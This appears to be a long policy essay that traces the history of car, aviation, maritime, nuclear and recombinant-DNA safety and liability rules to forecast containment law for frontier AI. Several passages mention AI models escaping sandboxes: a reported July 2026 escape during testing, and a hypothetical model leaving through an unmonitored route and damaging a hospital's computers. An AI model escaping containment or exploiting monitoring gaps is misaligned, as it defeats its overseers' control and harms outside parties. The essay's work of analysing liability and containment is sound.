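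For decades, American traffic safety policy focused on drivers and roads and did little to regulate the car itself. By the mid-1960s, around 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Engineers and doctors who studied the injuries had shown that much of the harm came from a second collision, when the occupants hit the inside of the car. A rigid steering column, for example, could kill a driver who might otherwise have survived the crash.

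The focusing event for federal car safety regulation was a scandal rather than a crash. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused manufacturers of neglecting safety in their designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologized before a Senate subcommittee. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. The Act gave a federal agency power to set safety standards for new cars, and from 1968 these covered seat belts, padded interiors and steering columns that gave way on impact.

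Congress told the agency to base its first standards on existing ones. Many came from specifications that the federal government had written, under a 1964 law, for the cars it bought. Those specifications would have been a better guide than Nader to the technical content of the 1968 rules. It would have been much harder to predict that Congress would leave manufacturers to certify their own cars, when it had made drug companies submit their evidence before selling. Like Grey's clause of 1865, the Act preserved lawsuits, so a manufacturer that met the federal standard could still be liable under the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case.

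Aircraft reached this point 40 years earlier. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 provided for federal licensing of pilots and checks on whether aircraft were fit to fly, only 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. The industry had asked for regulation because it lacked the trust of passengers and insurers. Cars had killed far more people by then, so the size of the danger again does little to explain which rules came first.

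### One accident under two rules

Judge Learned Hand expressed the reasoning behind negligence as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a baker's van loses a wheel on a hill and rolls into a grocer's window, doing $2,000 of damage. Checking the wheel nuts each morning takes 50 cents' worth of the driver's time and cuts the chance of losing a wheel that day from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, which prevents an average of $1.60 of damage a day (0.0008 × $2,000). If the baker skipped the check, a court applying negligence would probably make him pay, because reasonable care called for a precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented.

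Now suppose the driver did check the nuts, but the wheel came off because of a hidden crack in the metal. Finding such cracks would cost $5 a day and prevent only 40 cents of damage. Because the baker took reasonable care, the grocer bears the $2,000 loss under negligence, whereas the baker pays it under strict liability.

Strict liability would not make this baker inspect for cracks, because paying for the occasional window is still cheaper. But it would add an average of 40 cents a day to the cost of running the van, so he might make fewer trips. It also spares the grocer from proving what the baker did wrong, which matters most when the defendant holds the evidence, as a company would if it kept the only logs of its own tests.

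### The car as a wild animal

Owners of dangerous animals were strictly liable for the harm the animals did, and lawyers for accident victims tried to bring cars under the same rule. In September 1905, a boy named Branch Lewis Jr. stepped into a street in Atlanta, and a car hit and killed him. The driver, Percy Pybus, was 19 and had no license. The car belonged to Martin Amorous, whose son had lent it to Pybus. The boy's mother sued Amorous and the two men who ran the garage where he kept the car. Her lawyers argued that a car was like a ferocious animal, so anyone who kept one was liable for the harm it did.

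Powell (1907), writing for the Georgia Court of Appeals in *Lewis v. Amorous*, rejected the comparison between cars and ferocious animals. He wrote that the danger was "the ferocity of those who drive them" and that a car left alone was usually harmless. Pybus, the driver, was a responsible person acting on his own account, so the court held that his actions, not those of the people who had let him get at the car, were the legal cause of the death. A criminal court had already convicted him of involuntary manslaughter.

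Powell also observed that many states had regulated cars but Georgia had not, and that judges would apply the general law until it did. Georgia passed regulations within three years. In *Williams v. Raper*, Evans (1913) describes a suit by a man whose horse had bolted when a car came round a sharp bend at a reported 40 miles per hour. The plaintiff pleaded negligence and cited an Act of August 1910 that set a limit of 6 miles per hour on such bends. The statute supplied the standard of care, and the plaintiff only had to show that the driver broke it.

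The owners' victory was less lasting, because courts and legislatures in many states later made them liable when relatives, or others with permission, drove carelessly. In 1920 Florida's Supreme Court called the car a dangerous instrumentality, but it did so to make owners liable for negligent drivers, and liability still required negligence. Later law was consistent with *Lewis* on the main question, and careful drivers are generally not liable for accidents that reasonable care could not have prevented.

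The analogy with animals would fit an AI model better than it fitted a car, because a model can escape on its own, as models under test did when they got out of a sandbox in July 2026. Powell's reasoning depended on a human coming between the machine and the harm, so a court could accept all of it and still decide differently about a model that acted without a human in between.

### When flying stopped being extraordinary

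Courts were stricter about flight at first. In 1822 a New York court made a balloonist who landed in a vegetable garden pay for the damage, including what the crowd trampled when it rushed in to help. Around twenty states adopted a 1922 model law that made aircraft owners strictly liable for harm on the ground.

The *Restatement of Torts* took the same position in 1938. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes the Restatements to summarize court-made law. They do not bind anyone until a court adopts them. The 1938 volume imposed strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, meaning those that carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate and that were not a matter of common usage. Driving did not qualify because so many people did it. Flying met both conditions at its stage of development in 1938, when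 even a well-built and well-flown aircraft might crash on someone's house.

Both conditions depend on facts that change. Aircraft became more reliable, and after the Second World War millions of people flew. The body that had proposed the 1922 model law withdrew it in 1943, and state after state repealed its version or let its courts apply negligence. The *Second Restatement*'s 1977 volume on the subject replaced the old definition with six factors, including the size of the risk, how common the activity was, whether it suited its location, and its value to the community. However, it kept strict liability for harm on the ground from aircraft in a separate section, which most states did not follow. Washington's Supreme Court rejected that section in 1987, in a case where a plane had run out of fuel and landed on a man's garage. By then, only about six states still had the strict rule.

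A lawyer in 1938 who expected the existing rule to last would have been wrong about most of the country. The Restatement's wording supported a better forecast, because it tied the rule to the state of aviation at the time. Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability by statute in 1957, before courts could work through a similar sequence for reactors. With AI, courts may distinguish between activities by whether they are in common usage. Hundreds of millions of people use the models, but only a handful of companies train the most capable ones, so a court could treat use as ordinary and frontier training as abnormally dangerous. It would first have to find that care cannot make the training safe, which developers would contest.

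### Two tugs without working radios

If negligence is the usual rule, liability depends largely on how courts decide what reasonable care requires. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held that common practice in an industry does not fully determine that standard.

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges north along the Atlantic coast. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, around midnight on March 8. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost a barge. A government station at Arlington, Virginia, broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten at night. The master of another tow picked up the morning forecast, which mentioned increasing winds, and took shelter behind the breakwater. Three more tows followed. The evening forecast was worse. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received neither forecast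 because the only radios on board belonged to crew members and did not work.

Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, and the others left radios to their crews. Hand noted that a suitable set cost little, worked reasonably well if someone maintained it, and protected the barges greatly. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. Hand reasoned that common practice is usually a fair measure of prudence, but that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device. He wrote that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The court held the tugs unseaworthy and their owner partly liable.

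No statute had required the owner to fit a radio. A court set the rule in 1932 and applied it to a voyage in 1928. This makes liability awkward for anyone forecasting containment rules, because a company learns exactly what the law required of it only after the accident.

Later courts have generally treated industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, not as a full defense. In 1974 Washington's Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people that young. But in a 1996 case about boats, a federal appeals court warned against concluding without good reason that a whole trade had fallen behind on safety. In *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein still defends custom in a wide range of accident and contract cases. The case for relying on custom is strongest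 where the people at risk helped to shape it, as barge owners can by choosing among towing companies. Outsiders harmed by an escaped AI model would have had no such influence on the developer's practices.

Matching its competitors' sandboxes would help an AI laboratory in court, but the laboratory could still be found negligent. Suppose five companies all leave a route from the sandbox to the internet unmonitored, and a model gets out that way and damages a hospital's computers. A monitoring tool that would have caught it was on sale for a small fraction of the cost of the test. The hospital's lawyers would have a good argument under *The T.J. Hooper*. If four of the five had bought the tool, the case against the fifth would be stronger, because falling below common practice is itself evidence of carelessness. Under a federal duty of care for AI developers proposed in 2026, judges would probably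 still have to decide whether following industry custom is enough.

The comparison is weaker than that example implies. Hand was considering a cheap device that demonstrably worked, and other masters had received the warning and acted on it. Few containment measures have a record like that, and a court has little basis for calling the absence of a precaution negligent if it cannot tell whether the precaution would have stopped the escape. The precedent may also be less bold than its reputation suggests. According to Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a study aid for law students, testimony at the trial indicated that about 90 percent of coastal tugs had radios. If so, most tugs had radios even though few owners supplied them, and the two that lost their barges lagged behind common practice on the coast.

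There are legal obstacles too. *The T.J. Hooper* was a maritime case between businesses with contracts, in which the owner owed a duty to provide a seaworthy vessel. State courts, which decide most accident law, find Hand's opinion persuasive but do not have to follow it. They also often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which may be most of the harm an escaped model causes. If a model escapes and harms no one, nobody has a reason to sue, so no court would decide how well its developer should have contained it.

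## Nuclear weapons and power from 1945 to 2026

Courts and accident victims played little part in the first rules for nuclear technology. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and within a year its government had proposed putting every dangerous nuclear activity in the world under one international owner. This plan was based more directly on the danger than any steamboat bill was. Its designers asked what would keep people safe and derived a rule from the answer, so the plan is a good test of whether a rule derived this way predicts the actual law.

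### A single owner for the world's uranium

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out how to control atomic energy. Acheson's committee relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority. The consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They finished the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March.

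Lilienthal's group rejected the obvious solution, which was to let countries run their own nuclear plants and send inspectors to check them. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to prove that nobody was diverting some of the output. They would need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, and the group doubted that able scientists would want to spend their careers policing other people's work.

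The group proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium. It would also research explosives to stay ahead of anyone trying to cheat. Countries and companies could still do safer work under license, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. This division of work would make cheating much easier to recognize. Any enrichment plant under national control would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to find out what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its own soil would gain no decisive lead.

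Some of the technical reasoning was too hopeful. The group thought engineers could "denature" nuclear fuel by adding other isotopes, so that the fuel would run a reactor but be very hard to use in a bomb. This works reasonably well for uranium but not for plutonium.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go further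 without Soviet consent.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects historians' and policy researchers' explanations for the Baruch Plan's failure, including the beginning of the Cold War, reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet government also saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. It was already working on its own bomb, and under Baruch's timetable it would have had to stop while the United States still had a stockpile. Some American officials thought they could wait. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

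Few of the plan's supporters would have been very confident that it would succeed. They were describing what they thought the danger required, and they may well have been right about that.

### Secrecy, licenses and inspections

Seven weeks after Baruch's speech, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It adopted the idea of public ownership but made the American government the owner, through a new Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned all the material that could sustain a nuclear explosion and nearly all the plants that made it. The Act also treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private researcher. It ended most cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the wartime bomb. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

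Secrecy was the containment rule of those years, but Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's work on this espionage. Ord concludes that AI developers should not delay safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead at the end of development.

By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, and American companies wanted to build power stations. That year a second Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors with a license from the commission. In less than a decade, American policy had gone from a proposed world monopoly to a national one and then to licensed private ownership. The commission had to both promote and regulate the industry, and critics attacked this dual role for years. In 1974 Congress gave regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

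The international rule, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, came later still. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate toward disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear power, as long as they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. Hatz reports one researcher's view that the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

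These inspections, called safeguards, work much like an audit. A country declares its nuclear material and records every shipment in and out. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to check that nothing moves between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, before anyone could turn it into a bomb.

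An audit of declared material can miss undeclared material. Lilienthal's group had worried about inspectors' limits in 1946. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered that it had been running a secret enrichment program. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

| Question | Plan of 1946 | In force by 1970 |
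|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | The spread and use of atomic bombs | Mainly their spread |
| Whom does it bind? | Every country, including the United States | Countries that joined, with stricter duties for those without bombs |
| What instrument? | An international owner of mines and plants | A treaty with inspections, alongside national licensing |
| How strict? | No dangerous plants under national control, and no veto over punishment | Dangerous plants allowed if declared and inspected, and the veto kept |
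| When? | Before other countries had the bomb | After five countries had tested one |

The 1946 plan's analysis of the danger held up better than most early accounts of the dangers of boilers or cars, but the plan was wrong about nearly everything else. Better knowledge of the risk would not have corrected the forecast, because the missing information was what the Soviet Union would accept.

### Kennedy's forecast

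At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four. He thought a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25. By the end of the 1970s, no more than eight countries had built a nuclear explosive, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Nine countries have nuclear weapons now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

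Kennedy's number was far too high, but he had qualified it with "unless we are successful", referring to the talks on banning nuclear tests. Governments signed a partial test ban that August and the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. It is hard to say how much of the difference these treaties explain, because American promises to defend allies and the cost of a weapons program also discouraged countries from building bombs. But old forecasts of danger can look wrong because people acted on them, so it would be unfair to count Kennedy's as a simple miss.

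### Who would pay for a reactor accident

Congress invited private companies into nuclear power in 1954, but they were reluctant to enter because one bad accident could bankrupt them. A government study in March 1957 estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Insurers had never seen such an accident and would cover only $60 million per plant.

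Congress responded that September with the Price–Anderson Act. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) describes the law's aims as guaranteeing money for the public after an accident and removing a barrier to private investment. A reactor owner had to buy the $60 million of insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped total liability at $560 million, 8 percent of the worst-case estimate for property damage alone.

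Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 to last ten years. Supporters expected that by 1967 engineers would have largely solved the problem of reactor safety, and that insurers would have enough experience to write ordinary policies. Congress instead extended the Act in 1965, 1975, 1988, 2005 and 2024. The last extension was for 40 years, to the end of 2065.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share of compensation for reactor accidents with a pool that reactor owners would pay into after one occurred. By 1982 private insurance and the pool together covered the full $560 million in liability for large reactors. A forecaster in 1957 who expected the public subsidy to shrink would have been partly right, even though the cap on liability survived.

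NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains how the two layers work today. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. If an accident did $2 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay about $15.8 million for each reactor, even if their own plants ran safely. Every owner therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others operate.

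A 5 percent surcharge brings the liability cap to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. If damages exceeded the cap, Congress would decide whether to provide more. After a severe release, owners must also give up most of their legal defenses, which makes them almost strictly liable up to the cap.

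The pool has never had to pay. The most expensive American accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer. Supporters of the Act say it guarantees victims quick payment, while critics call it a subsidy that hides the real cost of nuclear power. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan partly supports the critics. Press reports put the damage to the public there at more than $90 billion, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

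The 1957 liability limit of $560 million also still applies to reactors below 100 megawatts, which do not belong to the pool. The American company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each, for a total of 462 megawatts. Because the law measures each reactor separately, the whole plant would fall under the old limit. The NRC has been studying ways to raise the coverage. Congress chose the 100-megawatt line when designers were making reactors larger, and the line now has the same weakness as Britain's old legal definition of a locomotive.

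### The dose model and the order to reconsider it

Radiation limits show how a rule can change when the evidence about the harm has not. A large dose of radiation kills enough cells to cause burns or sickness, but a dose below a certain threshold does not. Radiation can also cause cancer. A larger dose makes cancer more likely, not more severe, and nobody has found a dose below which the added risk is zero. Regulators therefore assume that the added risk is proportional to the dose, however small, which is called the linear no-threshold model. A common estimate is about 5 cancer deaths for every 10,000 people who each receive one rem, the American unit of dose.

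Evidence from survivors of the atomic bombs supports the model down to about 10 rem. Below that, the effect is too small to detect. If 100,000 people in a town each received 0.1 rem, the American annual limit for a member of the public, the model would predict five extra cancer deaths. About 20,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily make that number 100 higher or lower, so no study of the town could show whether the five extra deaths happened.

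If every dose carries some risk, even doses below the legal limit are worth reducing. American rules have therefore also required companies to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Suppose extra shielding during a repair would spare a crew a combined 4 rem. Under the model, this gives about one chance in 500 of preventing a death. If the shielding costs $1,000, the plant should probably install it. At $1 million, the plant would be spending the equivalent of $500 million per death prevented, and ALARA would not require the shielding. This reasoning resembles Learned Hand's test for negligence, and it leaves the same room for disagreement about what is reasonable.

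For years experts recommended stricter rules. Around 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of specialists, proposed cutting the limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2. The NRC kept its limit at 5. In 2008 its staff recommended moving closer to newer international advice, but the agency dropped the project in 2016. In 2015 some petitioners asked the NRC to abandon the linear model and ALARA, partly on the theory that small doses are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021, saying that no authoritative scientific body supported using that theory in regulation and that ALARA required only reasonable efforts.

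On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both and consider fixed limits instead. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order described the existing model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The administration wanted American nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, connects this goal to rising electricity demand from data centers and AI.

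The NRC's proposal, published in July 2026, keeps the linear model because the agency found no alternative with enough scientific support, but it removes ALARA. Companies would follow a "graded approach", taking additional precautions as doses pass fixed levels below the legal limit. The NRC also rejected basing cancer limits on a safe threshold. According to a 2020 analysis it cited, a threshold, if there is one, is no higher than 1 rem. The limit for workers is 5 rem a year, so a limit based on a threshold might have been stricter than the current one, which the president wanted to relax.

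The NRC's main complaint was that ALARA had no clear stopping point. Plants varied widely in how much they would spend to avoid a given dose, and they generally spent far more than the agency's benchmark. The criticism is fair, but the NRC estimated that the changes would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, or roughly $100,000 per large reactor even if hospitals and other users of radioactive material saved nothing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency confirmed the science behind ALARA while discarding the principle that follows from it.

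The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the dose limits would not change. The proposal would keep the basic figures, but it would let workers exceed some annual limits if their average over several years stayed low enough, and it would let companies apply for higher limits for the public in particular cases.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called the proposal potentially the most significant revision of these standards since 1991. The comment period closed on August 31, and AIP reported that speakers at a meeting expected final rules in November. The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, had already dropped ALARA, the principle of keeping radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable."

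The NRC moved faster on licensing. In October 2026 it finalized a rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from military and Energy Department reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) calls this the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. A week later the agency set up faster tracks for disputed license hearings. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the agency issued a rule narrowing the work of its independent safety committee to new or especially important questions.

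Someone forecasting radiation rules in 2008 from the experts' advice would have expected tighter limits. After the 2021 refusal, the natural forecast was that ALARA would stay, and after the 2025 order it was that the linear model would go. All three forecasts would have identified the right harm, companies and agency, but they would have been wrong about how strict the rules would be, because a change in energy policy mattered more than anything scientists had learned about low doses.

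### Where the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear technology may be the most common model for proposals to control AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it, covering early attempts at control, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of approaches that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. However, the review has the selection problem that Geddes described, because it included only works that drew on the nuclear case and made recommendations for AI. This left out writers who considered the comparison and found nothing in it to recommend.

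Nuclear weapons and frontier AI are most alike in their inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips. Both are expensive, and few organizations can get enough of them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models. Many of the proposals in Hatz's review would therefore control chips much as nuclear rules control uranium. One researcher Hatz cites argues that inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones, if they concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance.

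The comparison weakens once a model exists. Nuclear safeguards depend on inspectors being able to notice that stolen plutonium is missing. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts the files will find none missing. Chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear engineers can separate peaceful work from bomb-making fairly clearly, for example by not enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas the same AI system may help design both medicines and poisons. They also note that models only a generation behind the best are often free to download.

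AI also differs from the first nuclear weapons in who builds it. Governments made the first bombs, but companies built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments built two. This suggests that the civilian side of nuclear history, with its licensed private reactors, may be a better guide to containment rules than the Baruch Plan. Several works in Hatz's review recommend that developers prove their systems are safe enough before going ahead, as reactor owners must, and people who want AI developers to be licensed often mention the NRC. However, engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail because they have long experience with similar parts, while AI developers have no comparable record of how often a new model will try to leave its sandbox.

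Some researchers look to Price–Anderson as a precedent for AI liability. Its second layer would be hard to copy because it divides a loss among 95 reactors. If five frontier developers had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, about 19 times what an owner could now owe for one reactor. The government would probably have to cover part of the loss, as it agreed to do for reactors in 1957. Congress would also need some idea of the worst case before setting a cap. In 1957 it had a rough official estimate of what a reactor accident could cost.

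## Recombinant DNA research from 1973 to 2026

The biologists who wrote the first rules for recombinant DNA in the 1970s had no estimate of the worst case, whereas Congress had one when it capped liability for reactor accidents. The research had made nobody ill, and nobody knew whether it could. The biologists still agreed on containment rules for experiments in their own laboratories, which makes this case the closest precedent for rules about untested AI models.

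The technique moves a gene from one species into another. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, separate from their main chromosome. A scientist cuts a loop open with an enzyme, mixes in DNA fragments from another species, such as a frog, lets the ends join, and puts the enlarged loop back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the frog gene along with its own. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the result is still almost entirely bacterial, because the added DNA usually amounts to less than a thousandth of the total. Scientists use such bacteria to copy genes for study and to make proteins such as human insulin.

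### The pause and the meeting at Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in some laboratory animals, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a fiftieth-anniversary account, his student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer course. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about it there and worried that the bacteria might carry cancer genes into the population. Berg was indignant, but he dropped that part of the work.

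Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed a method simple enough for almost any laboratory to use. Scientists began phoning Berg to ask for materials, and he learned that some had not thought at all about the risks of their plans. In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired published a letter in three leading journals. The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, mainly those that might produce bacteria with new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer viruses. The letter had no legal force, but Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that everyone observed the pause.

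People worried about gut bacteria that could cause cancer or digest plant fiber, and about drug-resistant microbes and new crop diseases. But there were also reasons to expect most engineered bacteria to die out. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives the example of a population in which 90 percent of the bacteria are engineered but grow 10 percent more slowly than their natural relatives. After 207 generations, or a little over eight days at one hour per generation, only one bacterium in a million would be engineered. The argument fails if the new gene helps the bacterium survive, as a drug-resistance gene does in a patient taking the drug.

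In February 1975 about 150 people, including 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast to decide how to end the pause. The organizers limited the meeting to laboratory accidents, excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. The scientists could not agree on which experiments were dangerous until the last evening, when the lawyers explained that scientists might be personally liable for an accident. The next morning the organizers proposed that most work resume under four levels of precaution, with the most worrying experiments still on hold. Nearly everyone accepted the proposal, but James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, voted against it.

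### The guidelines of 1976

A committee of the NIH, which paid for much of this research, met the day after Asilomar and spent more than a year turning the agreement into detailed guidelines. The NIH issued them on June 23, 1976. They were stricter than Asilomar's recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped organize Asilomar, explained to other scientists in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) that because the hazards were speculative, required containment would start high and come down only when substantial evidence justified it.

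The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment kept the organisms in the laboratory, and it had four levels:

- P1 was ordinary good practice, as in a hospital's microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for some operations.
- P3 also kept the whole laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed in and not out.
- P4 put every experiment inside an airtight cabinet, which scientists reached into through built-in gloves, in an isolated facility.

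Biological containment, which Talbot calls a major advance of the Asilomar meeting, meant choosing an organism that would die if it escaped. Most experiments used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. Ordinary K-12 with an approved plasmid or virus to carry the foreign gene counted as EK1. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the carrier until no more than one in 100 million cells could keep the foreign gene alive outside the laboratory. A milliliter of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so after a spill of that size, about ten cells at most would keep the gene alive. One EK2 strain needed nutrients that are scarce in nature, and bile would kill it. An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977 the NIH had certified a few EK2 systems but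 no EK3 system.

Every experiment needed both a P level and an EK level, because the bacterium would still be weakened if physical containment failed, for example through a torn glove. The table gives the requirements for experiments with DNA from animal viruses and for "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the pieces without knowing what most of them do.

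| Source of the foreign DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Frogs, fish and reptiles | P2 with EK2 |
| The same, from embryos | P2 with EK1 |
| Plants that carry no disease or toxin | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Animal viruses | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |

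Containment levels were higher for DNA from species closer to humans, because a primate's genes seemed more likely to work in a human body and its tissue more likely to carry a hidden virus that could infect people. Embryos seemed less likely to carry such viruses, so their DNA required less containment. No EK3 system was available, so anyone working with DNA from adult primate tissue had to find one of the few P4 laboratories.

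Scientists could use lower containment levels once they knew more about the DNA they were working with. A biologist looking for a chicken gene would start at P3 with EK2. If she first purified the fragment to 99 percent and had evidence that it held no harmful genes, she could lower one of the two levels, either to P2 or to EK1. After a shotgun experiment, she could move to P2 with EK1 once she had isolated a single line of bacteria and rigorously characterized it as harmless.

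The guidelines prohibited six kinds of experiment for the time being. Scientists could not use DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or cancer viruses, clone genes for very potent toxins such as botulinum, or make plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species. They could not release any recombinant organism into the environment, or give microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally if it might make a useful drug fail. They also could not grow more than 10 liters of a culture known to make a harmful product, though the committee could allow exceptions. Britain wrote its own rules in the same year and prohibited nothing outright.

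The NIH guidelines were conditions of funding, so they did not bind a company working with its own money. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grants. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that the guidelines were not law, but that an agency could enforce them against researchers who took federal money.

### The federal law that people expected

By March 1977 most people in the debate expected a federal statute and were arguing about its contents. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits had asked President Ford the previous summer to extend the guidelines to all research, and a committee of federal agencies concluded that this would require a new law. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for violations. Kennedy wanted a national commission of 11 members, most of them not scientists, to license laboratories. Talbot counts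 16 bills in 1977, while *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, by Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, counts 12 in that Congress. More than 100 witnesses testified, but no bill reached the floor of either house.

Local governments moved faster. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) while a board of residents studied whether to allow it. None of the board's members, who included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council enacted these recommendations in February 1977. Several other towns, along with New York State and Maryland,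 also made the guidelines compulsory.

These local laws made a federal one harder to pass because its supporters disagreed over whether it should preempt, or override, state and local law. Universities feared a different rule in every town. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard lobbied for a clause overriding local rules and withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the language on federal standards. Other supporters wanted towns to remain free to set stricter rules.

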